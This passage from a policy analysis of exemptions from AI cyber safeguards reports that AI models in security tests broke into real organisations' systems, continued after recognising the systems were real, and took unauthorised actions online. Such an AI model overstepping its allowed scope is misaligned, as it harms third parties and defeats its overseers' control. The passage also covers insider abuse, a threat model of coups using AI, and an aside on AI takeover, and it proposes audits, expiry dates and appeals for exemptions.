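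Williams kept selling while the FBI investigated. In June 2025 he signed a $500,000 contract for another tool, and he sent the code to the broker days before he met FBI agents. He told them that an insider could have copied the code onto a portable device, the method he had used. In August, agents confronted him with the contracts, cryptocurrency payment receipts and evidence of his anonymous email accounts, and he confessed.

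A judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison in February 2026. He must also pay $11.3 million in restitution, Zero Day reports, less than the $35 million prosecutors wanted. His lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products and that prosecutors had no evidence he knew the Russian government would get them. But Williams knew his buyer might be passing the tools on, because he had discovered a South Korean broker using code he had sold. He sold at least one more tool after that.

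A firm like Trenchant might well qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access, and its general manager would be an obvious person to sign the attestations. His requests for exploits would look like the firm's ordinary work.

### Incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks

In 2023, three Americans whose employers helped ransomware victims began carrying out ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's files until the victim pays. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at the security firm Sygnia, and Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino were ransomware negotiators at DigitalMint. They got the ransomware from a gang called ALPHV BlackCat in return for 20% of any ransom, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. One victim paid about $1.2 million. The attackers also caused a leak of patient data from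 a doctor's office.

Martino did far more damage through his job at DigitalMint. While supposedly negotiating on behalf of five of its clients, he told the gang how much those clients were prepared to pay and what their insurance would cover. The five paid a combined $75.3 million, according to CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months*.

DigitalMint says its controls included background checks, but offenders who have not been caught will usually pass these. Martino had worked in security since at least 2015, including at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. Court records show that he was already involved in crime when DigitalMint hired him in 2022. Martin joined the company after the conspiracy with Martino had begun, according to the Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims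 Sentenced*. The Justice Department's announcements do not describe any vetting of Goldberg.

DigitalMint learned about Martino from the Justice Department on 3 April 2025, about two years after the attacks began, and fired him the next day. In CyberScoop's *Feds say another DigitalMint negotiator ran ransomware attacks*, its chief executive said that "no organization can completely eliminate insider risk". Sygnia also fired Goldberg only after federal authorities alerted it. FBI agents interviewed Goldberg that June, and ten days later he flew to Paris. Police arrested him in September when he landed in Mexico City, according to CyberScoop's *Former incident responders sentenced to 4 years in prison*. The Justice Department did not say in its sentencing announcements what first led investigators to the three men.

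Goldberg and Martin each received four years in April 2026, and Martino received 70 months in July.

DigitalMint now requires its staff to negotiate on platforms that keep records for auditors, and one of its founders oversees every negotiation, according to The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences*. These measures would make some kinds of cheating harder, but Martino passed information to the gang through private channels, so records of the official negotiations would not have shown the leaks.

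All three men did the kind of work for which Anthropic offers Defense Access. Anthropic asks for background checks only in its two higher tiers, though such checks might not have helped in this case.

### Officials who spied on their partners

In August 2013, Senator Charles Grassley asked the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, about staff who had deliberately misused its surveillance powers. The agency's inspector general, George Ellard, replied in a letter that there had been 12 confirmed cases since the start of 2003 and that two more investigations were open (NSA Office of the Inspector General, 2013).

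At least eight of the 12 people had spied on a current or former partner. One employee suspected her husband of having an affair, so she monitored a foreign number she had found in his phone and collected his calls as a result. On his first day with access, a member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend, and said he had wanted to practise.

| How the case came to light | Cases | Time from misuse to discovery |
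|---|---|---|
| Audits of what staff had searched for | 4 | Four days in one case, within the same year in the others |
| The person's own admission, or a polygraph test | 5 | Up to seven years |
| A woman who suspected that an employee was listening to her calls | 1 | About five years after the misuse began |
| Not explained | 2 | Unclear |

When audits found misuse, they found it quickly. But in five cases the agency relied on an employee's admission or a polygraph, so it probably missed other cases. Polygraphs are unreliable at detecting lies, but the prospect of one can prompt a confession. In 2011, an employee with a test coming up admitted to a search he had made in 2004.

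That employee had tried to look up his own home number and his girlfriend's. The system blocked the first search because the number belonged to an American, but it returned records for his girlfriend, a foreign national. An automatic rule could check whose number it was, but not why he was searching for it. Classifiers on AI models have the same difficulty telling whether a request is authorised.

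The penalties were often light. The Associated Press' *NSA watchdog details surveillance misuse* (2013) reported that nearly all the workers could retire before the agency punished them. Ellard's letter supports a weaker claim, that seven of the 12 retired or resigned first. The others received penalties such as a written reprimand, a suspension or a reduction in rank. Ellard reported no prosecutions.

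The 12 cases don't establish a rate of abuse, because Ellard didn't say how many people had access. But they show that people who had passed government vetting used a powerful system for private reasons unrelated to espionage or money. An official with access to a less restricted model might be tempted to use it to break into a partner's phone for the same reasons.

Government teams can also apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access. They must meet much the same requirements as a company's red team, but don't have to provide evidence of their organisation's security programme.

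### What seat limits and other controls can do

The formula for leaks also gives the chance that an organisation includes at least one person who would abuse access. Let p now be the share of such people, spread at random among organisations, and n the number of approved users. The chance of at least two abusers is then:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

If one person in 1,000 is an abuser, these are the results for Anthropic's limits of 25 people (Specialized Access) and 75 (Red Team Access), and for a larger group:

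| Approved users | At least one abuser | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5% | 0.03% |
| 75 | 7.2% | 0.26% |
| 500 | 39% | 9% |

The last row could describe a large company with Defense Access, which has no default limit on users. The one-in-1,000 share of abusers is an assumption. If the true share were one in 10,000, the chance of at least one abuser among 75 people would fall to about 0.7%.

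A limit of 25 people instead of 75 cuts the risk in each organisation by about two-thirds. As with leaks, it makes the whole programme safer only if organisations exclude people who would otherwise have had access. A lower limit also helps after an incident, since investigators have fewer suspects.

Seat limits cap the number of people who have access at any one time. If a team of 75 replaces 15 people a year, 135 people will have had access after four years, and the chance that at least one was an abuser rises to about 13%.

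On its developer platform, Anthropic counts every administrator toward the limit, even those who do no security work. This is sensible because administrators control who gets access.

Role-based grants let an organisation limit access to the people who need it. If 20 of a company's 500 staff do security work, giving access only to those 20 lowers the chance of including an abuser from 39% to 2%. Anthropic recommends treating each grant like any other privileged access, with a separate role or workspace for each tier. Team plans can't limit access this way because the exemption covers every member. Role-based grants do little to prevent abuse by someone whose job requires access, and Williams would have had a good case for access to almost any tool his company owned.

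Background checks lower p, the chance that any one person abuses their access, but perhaps not by much. If they screened out one in five would-be abusers, the risk for a 75-person team would fall from 7.2% to 5.8%. Repeating the checks would catch some people whose circumstances had changed since hiring, but it would still mostly find those whose misconduct had already left some trace.

A stronger control would be two-person approval, in which a colleague must agree before a user can make a high-risk request, such as one for an exploit against a live system. Defeating this rule would take two abusers, and a 75-person team has a 0.26% chance of including two, about one twenty-seventh of its chance of including one.

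That estimate assumes the second person examines each request properly. If the second person approves disguised requests half the time, an abuser who tries three times has an 88% chance of success. Abusers may also recruit each other or end up in the same firm, as Martin and Martino did, which makes pairs of abusers more common than the formula predicts. A second person who is junior to the first may also find it difficult to refuse.

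Anthropic requires in-house red teams to get each test approved in advance. This is a weaker control than having a second person approve each request to the model, which Anthropic's published rules do not require. Requiring a second person's approval for every request would make the model very slow to use, so the requirement would probably work best for the small set of requests that only Specialized Access allows.

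All these controls depend on the people who run them. Trenchant put the thief in charge of investigating his own thefts, and AI companies could face the same problem with their leaders.

### Leaders with exclusive access

Some staff at AI companies can use models with fewer safeguards than any customer gets. For example, Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the usual safety training. *AI-enabled coups*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, considers what a small group could do with exclusive use of much more capable systems.

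The argument starts from the fact that people who seize power have always needed help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do this work would make their cooperation unnecessary. Forethought's researchers describe three ways this could happen:

- A political or military leader replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
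- The leaders of an AI company build secret loyalties into systems that armies and governments later use.
- A few people keep the strongest abilities in hacking, weapons development, persuasion and strategy to themselves, and use them to gain power.

Exclusive access is the danger most relevant to safeguard exemptions. The public version's refusal to help with a coup doesn't stop someone who has a version without that safeguard. Opponents who have only the public version might also be unable to use the model's full abilities to defend themselves.

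For this to happen, AI would have to surpass human experts in the relevant fields and be able to replace large numbers of people. The group would need a substantial lead over rivals and models that did what it wanted. Boards, courts and other governments would also have to notice too late or be unable to respond.

The assumption about hacking now looks quite plausible, given what GPT‑6.2 Astra did in AISI's tests. The assumption of a substantial lead is more doubtful, because several companies offer strong models, and competitors or governments could use them to defend themselves. But Forethought's researchers expect a lead could grow quickly once AI does much of the work of improving AI. Access to models without safeguards could also be concentrated if only a few people at each company can use them, even when several companies have equally capable models.

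Forethought's researchers recommend that developers train models to refuse to help anyone with a coup, including the developer's own executives and senior officials. Security should prevent unauthorised use of models without these safeguards, even by senior executives. Independent auditors should check models for secret loyalties, and developers should tell outsiders what their models can do and how the developers use their computing power. Developers should also share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups, so that no group has them alone. Governments should set rules for their own use of AI and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

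Sharing capabilities is the hardest of these remedies to reconcile with tiered access. When Anthropic extended Glasswing from about 50 partners to about 200, it made access less exclusive but gave many more people the chance to leak or misuse the model. A provider could reduce the conflict by sharing capabilities mainly for defence, or by letting independent groups see how it uses its models without letting them use the models. The best balance depends on how likely a coup is compared with ordinary misuse, and nobody has good evidence on that.

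Another objection is that the danger of AI systems seizing power for themselves deserves more attention. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter noted that a successful human coup would at least be evidence that the AI systems had obeyed. But the commenter also argued that attempting a coup would make an AI takeover easier, because the plotters would have to trust AI systems with power and could not easily use other people to keep those systems under control. If this is right, guarding against human plotters also gives some protection against AI systems that pursue their own goals.

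Anthropic has taken some steps that would help, though it did not present them as protection against a coup. By August 2026, it had reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights or customer data and expanded its monitoring of how staff use AI agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker protections, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Controls against accidents may do little to stop an executive who can order someone to switch them off. Forethought's proposal is more demanding because it would require security measures that the company's most senior people cannot override.

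### Accidents in testing

Models with reduced safeguards can also cause harm that nobody intended. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. It began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

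Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had turned off its usual classifiers and monitoring to measure what the models could do. The models still had their safety training. In each exercise, Claude was told to break into a fictional target and that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment.

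In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems in four runs and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the systems were real but continued. In another exercise, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, and 15 real systems ran it during the roughly one hour it was available. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

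Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked all of this. The earliest incidents dated from April, so records of them existed for about three months before anyone at Anthropic noticed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed either.

The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A customer whose staff ran 100 sessions a day would reach 23,500 sessions in about eight months, but its risk could be quite different. It could be lower, because Anthropic's tests encourage models to keep looking for a way in and customers may supervise their models more closely. But penetration testers often have to connect a model to real systems, where a mistake about the target can do immediate damage.

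AISI reported a separate incident on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty network setting can't explain this case. At the end of August, Anthropic blamed poor operational security for the incidents, but also said the models could reason away evidence that a system was real and would take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

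Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt new practices. Testers should normally run the model in an isolated environment with no internet access, and check the isolation before each test. They should state which systems and actions the exercise allows, and phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is safer than "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the setup is wrong. An automated monitor should stop any run that exceeds the limits and alert a person.

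Approved penetration testers can't always isolate the model, since a client may have hired them to test a live website. They can still allow it to connect only to the systems named in the contract. Anthropic requires outbound network controls for Red Team Access, which could stop a model from reaching another company's systems if customers set them narrowly enough. In August, Anthropic said it was also developing practices for partners who use Mythos 5.

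## Auditing the decisions to grant exceptions

A provider can watch every approved user closely and still approve too many. Reviewers hear from the applicants they refuse, who complain or take their business elsewhere, but rarely from the people who bear the risk of an approval, because a misused model could attack anyone's computer. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's community forum, several users who couldn't get OpenAI's exemption said they had moved to Claude, in some cases because Anthropic had approved them.

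Exemptions also pile up because holders want to keep them and nobody else asks for them to end. If a provider approves g new applicants a year and no exemption expires, it has gt exemptions after t years. If each exemption lasts one year and a share r of holders renew, the total levels off at g/(1 − r). With 1,000 new approvals a year and 80% of holders renewing, the total levels off at 5,000. Without expiry, it would be 10,000 after ten years and still rising, and some of those exemptions would belong to people who had long since stopped doing security work.

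A growing workload makes it harder to revisit old decisions. According to GAO, BIS processed 24,782 licence applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, an increase of 53%. The part of BIS that handles licensing had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024.

### Licence conditions that BIS removed

Other departments review export license applications alongside BIS, which is a safeguard against BIS being too lenient. These departments often agree to a sale only on certain conditions, but GAO found in its 2025 report that BIS had sometimes removed the conditions without consulting the departments that had asked for them.

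Defense officials identified seven such licences. In each case, the departments had disagreed about the application, and an interagency body called the Operating Committee had settled the dispute by agreeing on conditions. BIS then removed one or more of those conditions.

BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven licences and said it had ultimately imposed conditions on the other two. It cited a memorandum on standard licence conditions that it had sent to the departments in November 2014. BIS said the conditions it removed from three of the five licences repeated assurances the exporter had already given. It said the conditions on the remaining two of the five concerned items or uses that were not part of the application or did not apply to the sale.

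If BIS was right, removing those conditions may have done little harm. But Defense officials said the leaders of both agencies agreed that the memorandum did not let BIS remove conditions on its own. They also called it outdated and confusing, and weren't sure the other departments had ever accepted it.

Defense Department staff found the removals by chance when they looked up old licences as precedents for new applications. The seven cases they found are therefore weak evidence of how often removals happened.

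BIS told GAO that it had agreed in 2023 to send disputed conditions to the departments for discussion instead of removing them. GAO doubted this would be enough, because in these seven cases BIS had removed the conditions after such discussions had ended.

The departments also had trouble getting the information they needed to review an application. BIS writes reports on the reliability of some foreign buyers and keeps them on a classified website that few people in the other departments can open. Energy officials said they didn't always know that a report existed. Officials sometimes recommended denying an application just to start the dispute process, which required BIS to share more information.

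GAO made four recommendations to the Commerce Department:

- Make a long-term plan for the staff BIS needs.
- Give the reviewing departments access to all relevant information on each application.
- Consult them before changing conditions they recommended.
- Agree with them on written guidance about conditions.

Commerce accepted all four, but in December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further. GAO lists them all as open.

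The same thing could happen with Anthropic's Specialized Access, which the company reviews together with the US government. An official might agree to an exemption on the condition that the holder tests only one named power company. Anthropic's published rules don't cover whether the company could later drop that limit without telling the official.

### Exemptions as a route to misuse

Anthropic was already treating exemptions as a possible route to misuse in May 2025, before it had a cyber programme. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some users with a legitimate business need could use models without the classifiers that block help with such weapons. The report listed exploiting these exemptions as one of seven ways an attacker might get sustained help from a model. An attacker could win approval as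 a trusted customer or steal a trusted customer's API key.

The company's own policy required it to set criteria for exemptions and show that other controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance". The controls it described were:

- manual vetting of the organisation's legitimacy, its compliance with Anthropic's policies and its information security
- security requirements for trusted users
- continuous monitoring of how they used the models
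- searches for leaked API keys, including on black markets, with particular attention to organisations that held exemptions.

If Anthropic learned of a change that could seriously weaken its safety argument, a senior official called the Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. Anthropic concluded that misuse through an exemption was unlikely.

The public version of the report gives much less evidence for that conclusion than for its claims about classifiers. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier set of classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight. The report doesn't describe a similar test of the vetting, such as having testers apply under false pretences, or give the number of exemptions.

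Attackers might not have needed an exemption. According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the failure on Anthropic's contractor platforms left the biological and chemical weapons classifiers off from the same month until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the records of what the classifiers would have flagged. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many had no screening that could have kept out someone seeking such weapons.

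When Anthropic found the gap, it had a Claude model search the old conversations. The model marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen conversations from the safety testing, and found no clear misuse.

An audit of approved applications would have missed this gap, because nobody had applied. In May 2025, Anthropic had promised to list its deployed models on different products and assess whether its classifiers and access controls still worked there. But its first risk report, in February 2026, did not cover the contractor platforms. An auditor would therefore have to start from the accounts on which safeguards are off, and then look for the decision that allowed each one.

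The search for leaked keys also had limits. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic discovered that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key. The models they could use included Mythos Preview, which ran without the biological classifiers for about two weeks of that time.

### What the companies publish

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection criteria | Lists of accepted evidence for each tier | General factors, such as identity, risk and intended use |
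| Number approved | About 200 organisations in Project Glasswing, announced in June 2026; no figure for the Cyber Verification Program | "Thousands" of people and "hundreds" of teams, announced as a goal in April 2026 |
| Number refused | Not published | Not published |
| Number withdrawn | Not published | Not published |
| Outside review of decisions | The US government helps to review Specialized Access applications; no published audit | No published audit |

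The Glasswing figure comes from The Star's *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026), and the OpenAI figure from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Neither figure shows how many people can use a less restricted model today.

Publishing counts of exemptions would not be difficult. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, for instance, shows that the company sent 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. Anthropic could add exemptions to the same half-yearly figures.

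The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints members of Anthropic's board, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It did not request one for the August report, according to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and he thinks it should next time. An outside review might still not cover cyber exemptions, because the report's main risk assessments leave out cyberattacks. Anthropic did have Claude review a draft, with access to internal documents. Claude began by pointing out its own conflict of interest. The Next Web reports that it called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic published the criticism.

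### What the law requires

None of the three main sets of frontier AI rules that apply to these companies appears to require a public count or outside audit of exemptions.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest in principle. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), companies that sign the code recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. An exemption turns off a safeguard for someone, so a thorough assessment should include it. But this principle is general and doesn't specify what to publish. The chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, and they can choose to show compliance with the EU's AI Act in another way. The Commission may learn more than the public, because since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's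 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could probably meet these duties by describing its exemption programme in general terms. The law may change, since the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that a draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

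The framework under the US executive order of 2 June 2026 is voluntary, and law firms' summaries of it mention no duty to publish which trusted partners the government and the developer choose, or why. The director of the National Security Agency has the final say on which models the order covers, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. If officials also audited the choice of partners, they would be reviewing decisions they had helped make.

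### A record for each exemption

A provider could make its decisions much easier to check by keeping one short record for each exemption. The firm and all the details in this example are invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Holder | Larkfield Testing, 12 named testers, one workspace |
| Safeguard relaxed | Cyber classifiers, to the level for penetration testing; all other safeguards unchanged |
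| Purpose | Authorised tests of clients' web servers, run by Larkfield's own staff |
| Evidence | Testing accreditation, confirmed with the issuer on 8 October 2026 |
| Conditions | The model may connect only to systems named in a signed contract |
| Approver | Reviewer 14, seconded by reviewer 31; neither works in sales |
| Start date | 12 October 2026 |
| Expiry date | 12 April 2027, unless renewed |
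| Changes | 9 November: one tester left and one joined; agreed by reviewer 14 |
| Flagged uses | Five: four matched signed contracts, one involved an address outside the contract |
| Last review | 23 November: the address was a typing error and network controls had blocked the connection; exemption continued |

The "Changes" field is there because of what happened at BIS. It should keep the old wording of any altered condition and show who asked for the condition and who agreed to drop it. Anyone who asked for a condition could then get an automatic notice when it changed.

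Providers already hold much of this information. For example, Anthropic's approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), identifies the accounts affected and says that work such as basic penetration testing and bug hunting will no longer be blocked by default. Holders can also download their application and the terms they accepted. Anthropic would mainly have to add an expiry date, which its published rules don't mention.

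### What an outside auditor could check

An auditor could examine most of this record without seeing any prompts. The auditor would first compare all the records with the provider's list of accounts that have safeguards turned off. An account without a record might belong to a forgotten test, a customer whose exemption had expired or a platform like the one the contractors used. Software can check every account, so the auditor doesn't need a sample for this step.

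Auditors should also compare the agreed conditions with the issued ones on every licence, because a random sample is likely to miss rare problems. If the seven licences with changed conditions that the Defense Department found had been the only ones among the applications BIS processed in 2023, a random sample of 150 would have had less than a 3% chance of including any of them. Checking every licence would have found all seven.

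Sampling is more useful for checks that need human judgement. An auditor could contact the body that issued a certificate, check whether the approver followed the published criteria, and read some refused applications to see whether similar applicants got similar answers. If 2% of the records have faults, a random sample of 60 has a 70% chance of including at least one faulty record, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance.

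Flagged uses are harder to audit, since the text of a request may reveal a client's unpatched flaws. The auditor could still see how many flags there were, how serious they were, how long each waited for a reviewer and what the reviewer decided. To test the reviewers' decisions, the auditor could slip invented cases into their queue. A customer could also agree to show the auditor a few real cases, or a contract with the client's name blacked out.

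Auditors could also test the vetting by applying under cover with weak or misleading evidence. Researchers who posed as customers of company-formation firms learned far more than they would have from reading the firms' policies. Senior staff at the provider would have to agree to the test in advance and keep it secret from the reviewers.

A list of everyone with a less restricted model would show hackers whom to target. Auditors should therefore work on the provider's own systems and see code numbers unless they need names. The public needs only the number of applications, approvals, refusals, expiries and withdrawals in each tier, and the usual time to review a flag. Even these figures could reveal too much about a tier with only a handful of holders, so a provider could reasonably combine them with another tier's.

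An audit can show that the provider followed its own rules, but those rules may be too loose. It would not show whether a particular holder is honest.

### Expiry, withdrawal and appeal

An exemption with an expiry date ends unless the provider decides to renew it. But renewals take work. The 9,485 approved accounts in the earlier worked example would need about 38 renewals every working day if each exemption lasted a year, and Anthropic's Red Team Access reviews are already running late. A sensible compromise might be for exemptions to last six months in the higher tiers and a year or more in the lowest, and to lapse automatically if nobody uses them for three months.

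A provider also needs to be able to end an exemption early. Anthropic can withdraw access for policy violations "in our sole discretion", but does not say who decides or whether the holder gets a reason.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said the company expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake, and linked to a form for reports and appeals. The October rules let refused applicants reapply but mention no appeal. Reapplying is less useful to applicants whose evidence was good enough the first time than to those who now have better evidence, since the same kind of reviewer may repeat the mistake.

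OpenAI notifies individuals when it revokes their access. It revokes access if they no longer meet the account-security rules or no longer have an eligible paid plan, and it may do so for other eligibility or policy reasons. They can reapply after fixing a security or payment problem, but approval is not guaranteed.

Some users say this has gone badly. One wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that their exemption disappeared without notice after more than a month. Support staff blamed the technical fault mentioned earlier and told the user to reapply, but the new check found the user ineligible, and staff said they could not restore the earlier result. In the other forum thread, a user lost access in July because a paid plan had lapsed. The user renewed the plan and submitted the same documents but could not regain access. OpenAI may have had good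 reasons that it did not share, but neither user could find out because there was no appeal.

People who lose their whole OpenAI account are better off in this respect, because OpenAI gives them an appeal form. Export applicants also have more protection. Under its rules, BIS normally has to tell them why it intends to deny a licence and give them 20 days to reply, and they can appeal a final denial.

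An AI provider can't wait 20 days to act while someone attacks a hospital, so it could separate suspension from withdrawal. Staff on duty could suspend an exemption within minutes if an account looked stolen or an attack seemed to be under way. Someone who had not approved the exemption would then decide within a few days whether to restore or withdraw it, and would record the reason. If the holder appealed, a third person would review the evidence.

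The provider could tell the holder what kind of problem it had found, such as a stolen login, work outside the approved purpose or an expired certificate, without revealing its detection methods. This could help a dishonest holder a little, but an honest one would know what to fix. A security team that lost access during an incident could also ask for a same-day decision.

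## Who is left out: fairness objections and replies

An appeal can help an applicant whom a reviewer wrongly refused, but not defenders whom the rules exclude or those who get access months after everyone else. Most complaints about exclusion concern an organisation's size, nationality or formal credentials, or the power of AI companies to decide who gets access.

### Large organisations first

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners in April. Ten were large American companies and the eleventh was the Linux Foundation, a non-profit. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview.

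Anthropic promised these participants up to $100 million in usage credits, an average of up to about $2 million each, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Some of the companies best able to pay for the model therefore used it for free. After the credits ran out, the price would be $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. A scan with 10 million input tokens and one million output tokens would cost $375. Many small organisations could afford that, if Anthropic gave them access and they had someone to deal with the results.

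The best reply is that small organisations run the same software as large ones. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a free program that many applications use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic reported the flaw, and the maintainers' fix protected everyone who installed the update.

Anthropic used similar reasoning when it added about 150 organisations in June. It estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small hospital would never qualify on that basis, but its patients benefit when its suppliers qualify.

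This reply has limits, because fixing shared software does not correct mistakes in how the hospital set up its own network, or find flaws in a program that only a few clinics use. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. If the number were 200,000, Glasswing's 200 members would make up 0.1% of it. When Anthropic (2026) launched a broader effort, the Cyber Mission, in October, it acknowledged that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

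### The dispute over sharing findings

Glasswing's partners had signed agreements to keep their findings inside the programme, which prevented them from warning smaller organisations about the flaws they found. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objected in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, which appears in his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). He argued that a large hospital or utility should be free to warn smaller ones that rely on similar software, with some vetting of the recipients. He asked OpenAI to allow the same in its programme.

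Gottheimer's office released the letter on 18 May and presented Anthropic's change of policy as a response to it. However, Quartz reports that Anthropic had started telling partners about the new terms the week before. The partners had reason to fear exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets, and the company said they had asked for confidentiality themselves because of those fears.

Under the new terms, partners may share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public. They must still follow responsible disclosure, which means giving a software maker time to fix a flaw before publishing details attackers could use.

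Partners may share what Mythos finds but are not required to. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* notes that JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, so smaller banks depended on firms like it to pass on findings. Quartz reports that some findings were already reaching community and regional banks. American Banker describes the new terms as the first formal permission for JPMorganChase to share its findings.

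Even a prompt warning may not help much. Rep. Latta's office noted in a congressional letter that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found were still unpatched on 7 April. Finding flaws had once been the hard part, but by late May Anthropic considered verifying, disclosing and patching them to be the bottleneck. Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner that makes security products, usually discloses fewer than five vulnerabilities a month, but it disclosed 26 in one day in May. A customer with one overworked IT manager would struggle to keep up.

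### Defenders outside the United States

In April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that British financial institutions would soon get Mythos. Other Europeans were still asking for it in May. Finance officials warned that European companies could fall behind American ones in preparing for AI-assisted attacks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted* (2026). OpenAI offered vetted European defenders a limited preview of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber.

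On 2 June, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. The US order restricting foreign nationals came ten days later. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA lost access to Mythos Preview, while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept it.

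The end of the controls did not immediately solve this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that the less restricted Mythos 5 was still limited to government-approved American organisations. ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) quotes an EU spokesman as saying that ENISA had earlier received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT‑6 Astra.

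Anthropic has to obey American law, and export licensing has always treated some destinations as riskier than others. A provider may also find it harder to investigate or sue a foreign applicant. But these arguments are weak in ENISA's case, because it is a public agency serving countries that are mostly American allies, and nobody doubted its identity.

Anthropic does not bar foreign applicants from any of its current tiers. But because the US government helps review applications for Specialized Access, a German power company might have to let US officials see how it tests its own grid.

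The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different complaint. It wanted to test a model before release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI but gave access to similar American organisations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, and British officials feared that American laboratories were becoming protectionist.

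Anthropic had not explained the decision when the report appeared. The company might have cited the unauthorised actions Mythos 5 took online during an AISI test in August, or the risk of a leak before release. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the reason was security, politics or something else.

Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would also lose access to new models from both companies. If OpenAI did withhold its models, it didn't do so for long, since AISI published its tests of GPT‑6.2 Astra on 1 December. Those tests showed the public how easily Astra could take over a hardened network. Other countries could lose this kind of information if only American agencies examined new models.

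### The complaint about nuclear suppliers

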